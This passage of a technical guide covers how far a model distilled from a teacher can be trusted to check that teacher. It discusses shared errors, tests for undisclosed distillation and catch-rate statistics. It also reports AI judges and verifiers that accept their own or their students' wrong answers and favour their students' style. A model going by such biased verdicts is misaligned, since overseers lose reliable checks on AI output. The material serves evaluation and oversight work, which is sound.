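True labels counter the teacher's errors directly, even if no one knows what they are. The student models that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained with nearly all the training weight on true labels did not pick up the misspelling planted in their teacher. A developer can also reduce the teacher's weight only for the classes it handles badly, as *Teacher's pet* does.

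At best, this remedy turns the distilled student into the control student. Even the control students in the jet experiment missed most of the teachers' errors, because the same jets were hard for them too. To catch more of these errors, the developer has to change which inputs are hard for the checker, as well as remove the teacher's influence.

### Labels from other teachers

A developer can instead take the training labels from models other than the one the student will check. The earlier example of easy and hard questions shows what this might achieve. In that example, each model has a 40% chance of error on the hard quarter of the yes-or-no questions and never errs on the rest. The models err independently on any given question. Suppose also that the student copies its training labels perfectly.

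| Source of the student's labels | Student's error rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model it will check | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority of that model and two others | 8.8% | 36% | 2.7% |
| One other model | 10% | 60% | 6.7% |
| Majority of three other models | 8.8% | 65% | 5.9% |

Leaving out the model that the student will check helps much more than adding teachers. A student trained on a majority vote that includes this model is more accurate than one trained on a single outside teacher, but it catches far fewer of the model's errors. Adding two more outside teachers raises the catch rate by only 5 points, because the same questions are hard for all the models.

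Real students copy less exactly, and real models from different families often share more errors than this, so the figures are only a guide. In the jet experiment, students tended to repeat their own teacher's errors more than another teacher's, which supports the main point. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, students of an unrelated teacher, Qwen-Image, also did not learn to draw floating objects. They scored about 96 on the contact prompts, while students of the original teacher scored 86.

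### A student from a different pretrained model

Starting the student from a different pretrained model weakens the hidden transfer in number lists, but it doesn't protect against errors that are plainly present in the training data. Wang and colleagues gave the original teacher's filtered pictures to Sana, a student with a different design and different pretrained parts. Sana's contact score fell from 89.9 before training to 77.2 after, which is about the same as the teacher's score. The jet students of all five designs also repeated almost the same number of their teacher's errors.

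Using a different base model is therefore a weak remedy by itself but worth combining with others. It can also make distillation from probabilities harder, because models from different families may divide text into different tokens. Tang and colleagues had to restrict the loss to tokens that both models shared.

### Answers confirmed by running or measuring

A developer can sometimes check an answer without using a model, for example by running a program or measuring the quantity that the teacher predicted. This is the best kind of filter where it is available, because the teacher's misconceptions do not affect the result.

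Filtering catches only the errors it tests for. The AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had all passed their tests, yet some failed on the same inputs outside those tests. Filtering for correct final answers also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and it did not keep the animal preference out of Yanagisawa and colleagues' student models.

Keeping only the teacher's confirmed answers can also leave gaps in the training data. If the teacher never solves a certain kind of problem, the student's training data will have no examples of it, although that is where the teacher most needs checking. The developer then needs correct answers from another source, such as a person or a different model.

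### What the remedies cost in accuracy

Keeping the teacher's errors out does not always make the student less accurate. The table lists how much several remedies changed the student's accuracy or test score. The experiments used different tasks, so the sizes of these changes are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Experiment | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the teacher's outputs | Wang and colleagues, number and position | +5.7 |
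| Penalise early changes in output | Yanagisawa and colleagues, mathematics, five models | −0.8 on average, −7.3 for Llama |
| Use only true labels | Mason-Williams and colleagues, small ImageNet student | −2.3 |
| Use only true labels | Goel and colleagues, language tasks | +3.8 |
| Use an unrelated teacher | Wang and colleagues, number and position | −2.9 or −6.7, depending on image resolution |
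| Use a different pretrained student | Wang and colleagues, number and position | −2.4 |

Using true labels lowers the student's accuracy when the teacher's outputs carry more information than the labels, and raises it when the teacher is weak, as in Goel and colleagues' experiment. The unrelated image teacher lowered the score on number and position, which the original teacher was specially trained for, but raised the contact score by about 10 points.

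Confirming answers by running or measuring them is the best place for a developer to start when it is possible, because it removes errors without relying on another model's judgement. When it is impossible, training the checker on labels from people or unrelated models is better than filtering the teacher's own answers more elaborately. Losing two or three points of accuracy may be worth accepting if the checker then catches more of the teacher's errors, but accuracy alone doesn't measure whether it does.

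## How to test a particular teacher and checker before relying on them

The number of errors two models share varies so much between pairs that a developer has to measure it for each new pair. To do this, the developer traces where the checker came from, collects cases where the teacher is wrong, runs the checker and a comparison model on those cases, and calculates how often each one shares the teacher's errors.

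### Tracing the checker's lineage

If the checker learned from the teacher, the developer should expect the two to share errors, even before testing. To find out whether it did, the developer can start with the checker's model card, technical report and licence, then read the same documents for every dataset and model named in them.

Checking only one layer of documents is rarely enough to find a model's dependencies. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that follows references from one document to the next. The system found 1,060 confirmed dependencies on other models and datasets for four well-documented language models, in chains of up to eight links. Between 75% and 82% of each model's dependencies came from outside the organisation that made the model. A single request to a general-purpose AI system found at most 314 dependencies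 across the four models, so a quick search will miss most of them.

Some of these dependencies involved models that the main documents never name. The paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant model, attributes its training data to OpenAI models. But its appendix mentions data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. SmolLM3 has a similar link to Llama, because its makers trained it on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier that had learned from Llama's ratings.

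The Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's output to improve other language models, with an exception for Llama derivatives. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether the SmolLM3 case breaks that rule. A licence that forbids such use doesn't prove that a model had no influence. A model that wrote the checker's training answers or verdicts is probably a greater concern than one that only selected web pages.

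These searches find only what developers disclose. When a vendor sells both a large model and a small one, the safest assumption is that the small one is a student of the large one unless the vendor says otherwise. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this kind of distillation as routine among leading developers.

### Why a different vendor is not enough

A checker may have been distilled from the teacher even if it carries another vendor's name. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had built. DeepSeek disclosed this, but other developers may not.

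In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). A Chinese expert quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) rejects the allegations as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and calls distillation a common technique.

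OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which followed in September, describes an operation that had been extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models since July. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company gave no hard evidence for this. A month later, International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on GPT-6 Astra's outputs.

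Most of these accusations come from competitors, and evidence that someone collected a model's outputs doesn't show which models they trained on them. An admission is stronger evidence. According to InternetUA's *xAI Ілона Маска під підозрами у використанні даних Claude від Anthropic* (2026), Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had partly used OpenAI's technology to train its Grok models, and called this industry practice. The article also cites press reports that xAI spent months distilling Claude for its coding models.

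Someone who wants to check Claude or a GPT model with one from any of these companies should therefore treat the lineage as unknown.

### Statistical tests for undisclosed distillation

When the documents don't show whether the checker was distilled from the teacher, a developer can look for traces of the teacher in the checker's behaviour. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* by comparing the suspected student with an earlier version of itself.

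They send the same prompts to several candidate teachers and collect the answers. For each answer, they measure how surprising the text is to the suspected student and to the earlier version. If $\ell_S$ and $\ell_R$ are the average surprise per token (the negative log-probability) for the student and the earlier version, and $y_i^{(k)}$ is candidate $k$'s answer to prompt $x_i$, then the candidate's score is

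$$f_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R(x_i,y_i^{(k)})-\ell_S(x_i,y_i^{(k)})\right]$$

The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher. For example, suppose candidate A's answers have an average surprise of 1.2 for the earlier version and 0.9 for the student, while candidate B's have 0.8 and 0.7. The student predicts B's answers better than A's, but so did its earlier version. A has the higher score because average surprise fell by 0.3 on A's answers and by only 0.1 on B's.

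This method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues distilled themselves. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. Without the earlier version as a reference, the student's own probabilities never identified two of the three teachers in the first experiment.

But a developer usually doesn't know whether any of the candidates is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore name the top candidate as the teacher only if it leads the runner-up by a minimum margin, which they set using students whose teachers they know. They tested the method on equal numbers of cases with and without the true teacher among the candidates, so guessing would be right half the time. The method was right in 82.9% of cases when they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher, but in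 only 60.5% when they had set it without any of that teacher's students.

The test also needs the checker's token probabilities, a suitable earlier version of the checker and, most importantly, the teacher's full reasoning. When it had only R1's final answers, the test never identified R1 as the teacher. Many commercial models hide their reasoning, so the test may fail for the teachers that developers most want to check. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the checker is independent of the teacher.

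A positive result can still be a useful warning. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released two months after R1 in 2025, R1 was the best match by a wide margin. Rawat and colleagues present this finding as preliminary, because real models may have several teachers that also learned from each other.

A second test relies on models that the tester trains for comparison, called shadow models. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained 50 small Llama models on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and 50 more on reference answers to the same questions. They measured how well each one predicted the teacher's reasoning, then asked which group a suspect resembled more. If $m$ of the 50 independent models match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does, the p-value is

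$$p=\frac{1+m}{50+1}$$

With 50 shadow models, a suspect that matches the teacher better than all of them gets a p-value of about 0.02, the lowest possible, so stronger evidence requires more shadow models. The test flagged all of the distilled suspects and none of the independent ones.

These conditions were favourable, however. Chen and Du note that the test assumes the questions came from the suspect's own training data and that the suspect and the shadow models were trained the same way. It may also require too much compute for large models. No suspect had learned from a different teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test can distinguish between teachers. But a developer with enough compute to run the test can also use the shadow models trained on reference answers as control students.

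The teacher's owner has better options. *Watermark Basins* (2026) detects 96% to 100% of students when the teacher's text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use certain structures when stating its conclusions in one subject, such as medical diagnosis. They could detect these structures in a student even when only 5% of its distillation data came from that subject. Only the owner can plant and check such marks, so a buyer would have to ask the vendor for the result.

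### Collecting cases where the teacher is wrong

However the two models are related, the developer needs cases where the teacher is known to be wrong. The correct answers must come from a source other than the two models, such as a qualified person, a measurement, the result of running a program, or an event that has since happened. An unrelated model is a poor substitute because it may share errors with both.

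Recent cases from the work the teacher will do are a better test than public benchmarks, which are convenient but risky. A model may have learned a benchmark's answers in training, and its errors there may be a poor guide to its errors elsewhere. Adhikesaven and colleagues found 25 links in which developers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to evaluate models, and 43 in which it entered training.

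How the developer finds the errors can also distort the result. If she looks only where the checker disagrees with the teacher, she will find only errors that the checker catches, and the catch rate will appear to be 100%. If she relies on customer complaints, her sample will contain too large a share of obvious errors. She can best avoid these problems by verifying a random sample of the teacher's answers, including those that nobody doubts. If the teacher errs 5% of the time, she will need to verify about 2,000 answers to find 100 errors. She also needs the other 1,900 or so, which are correct, to measure the false-alarm rate.

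Planting errors in correct answers is much cheaper, but the two kinds of test case mislead in different ways:

| | Natural errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| What they represent well | The mistakes this teacher makes, including any it passed on | Rare but serious mistakes, in any number |
| What they misrepresent | Errors too subtle for the verifiers, and errors too rare for the sample | Inheritance, because the teacher never made these mistakes |
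| Likely effect on the catch rate | Somewhat too high if verifiers overlook subtle errors | Too high if the checker shares the teacher's blind spots |

Planting an error in a report, such as an altered number, tests whether the checker notices plain mistakes, but not whether it learned the same misconception as the teacher. Planted errors can still rule out a checker, since one that misses a plain alteration is unlikely to catch a plausible mistake. The developer should report the catch rate for planted errors separately from the rate for the teacher's own errors, because an average wouldn't show how well the checker catches either kind.

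### Running a comparison model

The checker's catch rate alone doesn't show whether distillation caused its misses. The developer should run at least one other model on the same cases with the same instructions. The best choice is a control student. If she can't train one, the next best is an unrelated model of similar accuracy, provided she has traced its lineage too. The accuracy should be similar because a much more accurate model might catch more errors simply by being better at the task.

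She should also sample several outputs for each case, because Li and colleagues found that greedy decoding can hide an inherited error. If the checker repeats an error in 20% of its outputs, a single sample will probably miss it. The error will appear at least once in five samples 67% of the time, and in ten samples 89% of the time.

If the finished system will run the checker once per case, the relevant figure is the average share of samples in which the checker flags the teacher's error. Repeated samples make this average more precise for each case but don't add cases, so ten samples for each of 100 errors still provide evidence about only 100 errors.

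### Calculating the rates and their uncertainty

Suppose a teacher reads supplier contracts and gives the last date the customer can cancel. Lawyers review 2,000 of its answers and find 100 errors. The checker reads the same contracts, and any disagreement with the teacher counts as a flag.

| Cause of the teacher's error | Errors | Checker right | Different wrong date | Same wrong date | Catch rate (95% interval) | Same-wrong-answer rate |
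|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 40 | 30 | 4 | 6 | 85% (70–94%) | 60% |
| Ambiguous date format | 40 | 10 | 4 | 26 | 35% (21–52%) | 87% |
| Overlooked exception | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 10% (1–32%) | 95% |
| All | 100 | 41 | 9 | 50 | 50% (40–60%) | 85% |

The checker catches 50% of the teacher's errors overall. It catches most arithmetic slips but almost no overlooked exceptions, for which it nearly always gives the same wrong date as the teacher. If next year's contracts contain more exceptions, the overall catch rate will fall even though neither model has changed.

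The intervals show how far chance alone could move each figure. For a catch rate $c$ measured on $n$ errors, the 95% margin is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

With 100 errors and a catch rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The formula for this margin is unreliable for small counts, so the table uses the exact Clopper–Pearson method, as do Gorbett and colleagues. If a checker catches all of ten errors, its true catch rate could be as low as 69%. With 20 errors and a measured rate of 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

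The margin also holds only if the errors are independent. If 30 of them come from the same contract template, the developer learns little more from them than from one or two.

False alarms are easier to measure because correct answers are plentiful. If the checker disagrees with 95 of the teacher's 1,900 correct answers, its false-alarm rate is 5%, with an interval of about 4% to 6%.

The same 100 errors can show whether a control student does better. Suppose that the control catches 62. Treated as two separate samples, 50 and 62 out of 100 could easily differ by chance. But both models saw the same errors, so the developer can look at the cases on which they differ:

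| | Control catches it | Control misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker catches it** | 42 | 8 |
| **Checker misses it** | 20 | 30 |

The two models differ on only 28 errors, of which the control catches 20 and the other model catches 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so there is fair evidence that the control catches more. Its catch rate is 12 points higher, with an interval of about 2 to 22 points. The 30 errors that both models miss probably come from hard contracts, and training without the teacher would not have helped with those.

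More errors are needed to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60% reliably. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The number then depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Teacher errors needed | Verified answers, if the teacher errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One checker against a fixed target of 50% | about 195 | 3,900 |
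| Two checkers on the same errors, differing on 28% of them | about 220 | 4,400 |
| Two checkers on different errors | about 390 for each | 7,800 for each |

Few developers will verify 4,400 answers to detect a 10-point difference. A smaller test is still useful because it can reveal the much larger differences between types of error.

### Why agreement cannot replace known answers

When the teacher and checker agree, they may both be right or both be making the same error. Measuring how often they agree on thousands of unverified cases would still take far less work than verifying the answers. Gorbett and colleagues examined how much a developer can learn without known answers.

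In one experiment, models judged pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true.

In one of their examples, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction shows that they made an error. In the other four, they reject the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and it looks the same as two models agreeing on the right answer.

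They prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can measure these flips. If both models accept one claim and reject its opposite, the same verdicts would appear whichever claim was true. If both models in the example were right about the remaining 90 pairs, their verdicts would be compatible with a shared error rate anywhere from 6% to 100%.

The proportion of shared errors that a consistency check finds depends on the models. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. Training a checker to be consistent may therefore make its shared errors harder to detect without making them less common.

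Statistical methods that estimate accuracy from agreement don't solve the problem, because they usually assume that errors are independent. One such method underestimated the shared errors in most of the comparisons on film reviews. Confidence is more helpful. Gorbett and colleagues found that 10% of agreed claims were false overall, but 23% were false among the tenth on which the probes were least confident. Developers can review low-confidence agreed claims to find more shared errors to study, but not to estimate the catch rate, because the errors found this way aren't a random sample.

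Once the answers are known, it helps to separate the overlap in errors that the models' error rates would produce by chance from the overlap due to correlation. Gorbett and colleagues did this when they replaced written verdicts with probes. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Most of that drop came from the probes' greater accuracy, which reduced the overlap expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4%. The overlap due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

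In the contract example, the checker is wrong on 59 of the teacher's 100 errors and 95 of its 1,900 correct answers, or 7.7% of all 2,000 cases. If its errors were independent of the teacher's, it would miss only about 8 of the teacher's errors. About 51 of its 59 misses therefore come from the correlation between its errors and the teacher's, so a slightly more accurate checker with the same blind spots would not help much.

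Gorbett and colleagues had models judge fixed claims, not each other's answers. The researchers suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another's work, which is another reason to test the checker on the teacher's real output.

### Deciding whether to use the checker

The decision depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $e$ be the teacher's error rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Let $M$ be the harm that catching an error prevents, less the cost of reviewing and correcting it, and let $F$ be the cost of reviewing a correct answer. If a person judges every flag correctly, the checker is worth using when

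$$e\,c\,M>(1-e)\,f\,F$$

and the difference is more than the cost of running it. In the contract example, the checker catches 50 errors and raises 95 false alarms per 2,000 answers. Ignoring the running cost, it pays for itself if preventing a missed error is worth more than 1.9 needless reviews. To be cautious, the developer can use the unfavourable end of each interval, a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, which raises the threshold to about 2.9.

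She should also compare the checker with the alternatives. Reviewing 145 answers at random, the same number as with the checker, would find only about seven errors, so the checker makes good use of the reviewers' time. The control student is a stronger alternative. When it raises 171 false alarms, it catches 12 more errors than the checker but causes 76 more needless reviews. It is therefore the better choice if a missed error is more than about six times as bad as a needless review. But the interval for those 12 extra errors runs from 2 to 22, so the true break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 38. If a missed error is 20 times as bad, the checker is clearly better than having no checker, but the test is too small to show whether the control student is better still.

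When some errors do far more harm than others, the developer should apply the rule to each type of error separately. A missed exception might bind the customer to another five years, and the checker catches only 10% of those errors, or 32% at the most favourable end of the interval. So a lawyer should read every contract that contains an exception, even when the two models agree.

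## Using a distilled model as reviewer, voter or first-stage screen

A distilled model's catch rate in one role is a poor guide to its usefulness in another, because each role uses its output differently. A reviewer that shares the teacher's error leaves it uncorrected, while a voter that shares it can also cause another model's correct answer to be outvoted.

### The reviewer

Song's planted-error experiment compared a model's reviews of its own work with other models' reviews of that work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, with Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reviewer. A program matched the reviewer's findings to the 150 planted errors.

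Reviewing each item once, Claude found 56 errors in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, the 56.7% reported earlier. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's findings had been independent, they would have shared only about 24 errors and found 96 in total. Even reviewers from different companies therefore missed many of the same errors.

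The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 items with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. Song used only one outside model at each level of ability, so the design can't separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from the effect of using a different model.

The lightweight reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer errors on average than a fresh review by Claude or GPT-5.4. It found 20% to 24% of the errors, depending on whether it saw the original request, while Claude found 27% and GPT-5.4 found 38% to 40%. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, Claude did best on code, but every outside reviewer beat every form of Claude review on tutorials.

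The headline figure comes from a favourable pairing of one Claude round with one GPT-5.4 round. Claude's three rounds of fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and other such pairings found as little as 44.7% of the errors. The matching program may have undercounted Claude's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-round reviews in English.

Claude planted these errors on purpose, so it did not believe they were correct. A related reviewer should do worst on misconceptions it shares with the model it checks, and this experiment hardly tests that.

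### Independence or ability

Someone choosing a reviewer can prioritise a model whose errors differ from the teacher's or the model that is best at finding errors. Both priorities favour a strong, unrelated model, but they conflict when the only unrelated model available is weaker than a related one.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the broadest evidence for independence. The researchers tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to science questions. They measured a checker's usefulness by its gain, which is how much a model's accuracy would rise if it were asked for new answers until the checker accepted one.

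Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If a more closely related checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 9 points.

Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions when those solutions resembled their own. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

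One of the families was four students that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They followed the same pattern, gaining most when they checked other families and almost nothing when they checked themselves. R1 itself was not in the study, so the results show how students of one teacher check each other, not how they check the teacher. The gains from self-checking may also have been small because these students already reconsidered their work in 73% of their answers, which left less for a second check to find.

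*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated a model's leniency towards its own errors from its general leniency. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

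The case for choosing a more able reviewer is that a model can't find a flaw in an argument it doesn't understand. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked answers to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest checker and could not identify errors in the other two models' answers, even though it came from a different company than either of them. All three models caught Claude's errors most easily.

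A distilled student is related to its teacher and usually weaker, and both are reasons against using it to review the teacher's long arguments. It is a more plausible reviewer for narrow classification tasks, where it can be almost as accurate as its teacher, but even there the jet students caught few of their teachers' errors.

Hiding the teacher's answer from the reviewer is of limited help, because it keeps the reviewer from being swayed by the answer but doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. When Jin and colleagues had models solve a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the new answer repeated or was compatible with the error in 79% of cases.

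Asking a narrower question worked better. When a model's blind answer differed from the answer it had accepted, Jin and colleagues identified the smallest visible feature that would decide between them. A fresh session then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This reversed 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. Since most of the accepted answers were wrong, the check corrected 2,809 verdicts and made 1,064 correct ones wrong. A student reviewing its teacher could use the same approach, for example by looking up which clause sets a deadline before it sees the teacher's date.

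Repeated review can entrench a shared error. Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers over five rounds, guided by their own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and the checker had accepted them, while at most 6% had become correct.

### The judge

A consistent preference can distort a judge's rankings even if the judge rarely misses an outright mistake. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to overrate models similar to themselves. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge also favours models that learned from it.

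The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one Mistral and one Qwen student on each set of answers. Two students with different teachers then answered the questions in two public tests, and both teachers judged which answers were better.

If $w_{AA}$ is how often A's student wins when A is the judge, and $w_{AB}$ how often the same student wins when B is the judge, then A's favouritism is

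$$\frac{w_{AA}-\tfrac12(w_{AA}+w_{AB})}{\tfrac12(w_{AA}+w_{AB})}$$

The preference leakage score averages this figure for the two teachers. If each teacher picks its own student's answer in 62% of comparisons and the other student's in 38%, the score is 24%.

| Teachers that also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
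| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The measure compares two judges, so it can't detect a preference they share. GPT-4o and Llama may therefore have been biased even though their scores were near zero.

Judges also favoured models trained on their students' answers, with favouritism scores of 19% to 22%. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was only a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging students of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% for older members of the same family.

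Much of the favouritism seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier told three students' answers apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for one pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Favouritism was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

These scores don't show which judge was right, so Li, Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4. The rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other model. Adjusting its scores using held-out examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but telling it to avoid the bias did not help.

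In all these experiments, the teacher judged its student. A student that judges its teacher may have the same preference, because it learned to write in the teacher's style and may rate that style highly. This inference is reasonable but untested by these experiments. Such a judge is safest on questions where style matters little and someone can check its verdicts against known answers.

### A distilled verifier for other models' work

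A student can be useful for checking models other than its teacher. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) studied TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter agent that completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. At each step, the agent proposes eight commands and a verifier chooses one to run.

Without a verifier, the agent completed 50.0% of its runs on 98 tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier, it completed 68.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol is expensive to run at every step, so the researchers trained a copy of TMAX-9B on about 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons between commands. When the copy chose the commands, the agent completed 54.8% of its runs before this training and 57.1% after it.

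On tasks held out from training, the distilled verifier's top choice matched the teacher's 57.8% of the time, up from 38.5% before distillation. Clear verifier failures fell from 3,328 to 1,810. But the researchers looked for failures only where the verifier disagreed with the teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a sibling model, GPT-5.6 Terra, decided which disagreements counted as failures. If the verifier had copied a bad preference from the teacher, agreement would have risen and the mistake would not have been counted.

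Much of the fall in clear failures also follows from the increase in agreement. Clear failures dropped by 46%, while disagreements dropped by 38%, from 41% to 25% of individual comparisons, so most of the improvement would have occurred even if disagreements had remained just as likely to be failures.

Task completion is better evidence, because tests on the finished work decide whether a run succeeded. Distillation raised the success rate by 2.4 to 3.1 points with agents of three sizes, but on a harder set of tasks it lowered TMAX-9B's rate from 27.3% to 26.6%. The benefit is therefore plausible but small.

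This verifier had a strong teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a much weaker agent to check. The student gets a correct example to learn from when GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicts that a command will fail. But GPT-5.6 Sol usually fails to detect its own mistakes, so its verdicts on them are likely to be wrong too.

Suppose a teacher recognises 85 of 100 errors by a weaker model but only 20 of 100 errors of its own, and a student repeats 90% of its verdicts, right or wrong. The student will catch

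$$0.9\times85+0.1\times15=78$$

of the weaker model's errors, but only

$$0.9\times20+0.1\times80=26$$

of the teacher's. The same student is then a good checker of one model and a poor checker of the other. A vendor's figures for how well a distilled verifier checks models in general may therefore say little about how well it checks its teacher.

### The voter

Voting by a panel of models relies on most members being right when one is wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, they chose the better of two explanations. Each of these datasets supplied 1,000 items, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. In a fourth test, the judges chose the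 better of two chatbot answers.

The paper estimates how accurate the panel would have been with independent judges. It measures how often each judge confuses one label with another, separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot. It then uses those rates to draw each judge's votes at random and takes the majority.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges | Effective votes |
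|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Explanations, AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Chatbot answers, RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The panel was never meaningfully better than its best member, though identifying that member requires known answers. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. On MNLI, removing any of six judges made the panel more accurate, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced it to 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

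Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were wrong on 29 of these, or 9%. On another 22 items they were all wrong but did not all give the same wrong answer, so a person who reviewed every split vote would have seen those. People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

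Repeated votes from one distilled model may not help either. When Kang and colleagues had their distilled verifier vote five times on each comparison instead of once, the agent's success rate fell from 57.1% to 53.4%.

### Combining a student with its teacher

The nine-judge study does not identify any of its judges as another's student, and there is little published evidence on panels that include both a teacher and its student. On yes-or-no questions decided by majority vote, a panel of a teacher, its student and an outside model overrules the teacher only if both of the other models disagree with it. If the student catches 36% of the teacher's errors, the panel can correct at most 36% of them, however good the outside model is. Replacing the student with a second outside model would remove that limit.

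Averaging the models' scores is more flexible than counting votes. Suppose that neither model's scores are systematically too high or too low, the student's typical error is $k$ times the teacher's, and the correlation between their errors is $r$. An equal average has a smaller typical error than the teacher alone only if

$$k^2+2rk<3$$

If the student's errors are typically 25% larger than the teacher's, the average helps only when $r$ is below about 0.58, and if they are 50% larger, $r$ must be below 0.25. Giving the student less weight relaxes the requirement to $r<1/k$, where $k$ is the ratio of the student's typical error to the teacher's. The limits in these two cases are then 0.8 and 0.67. But the more closely a student imitates its teacher, the higher $r$ is likely to be.

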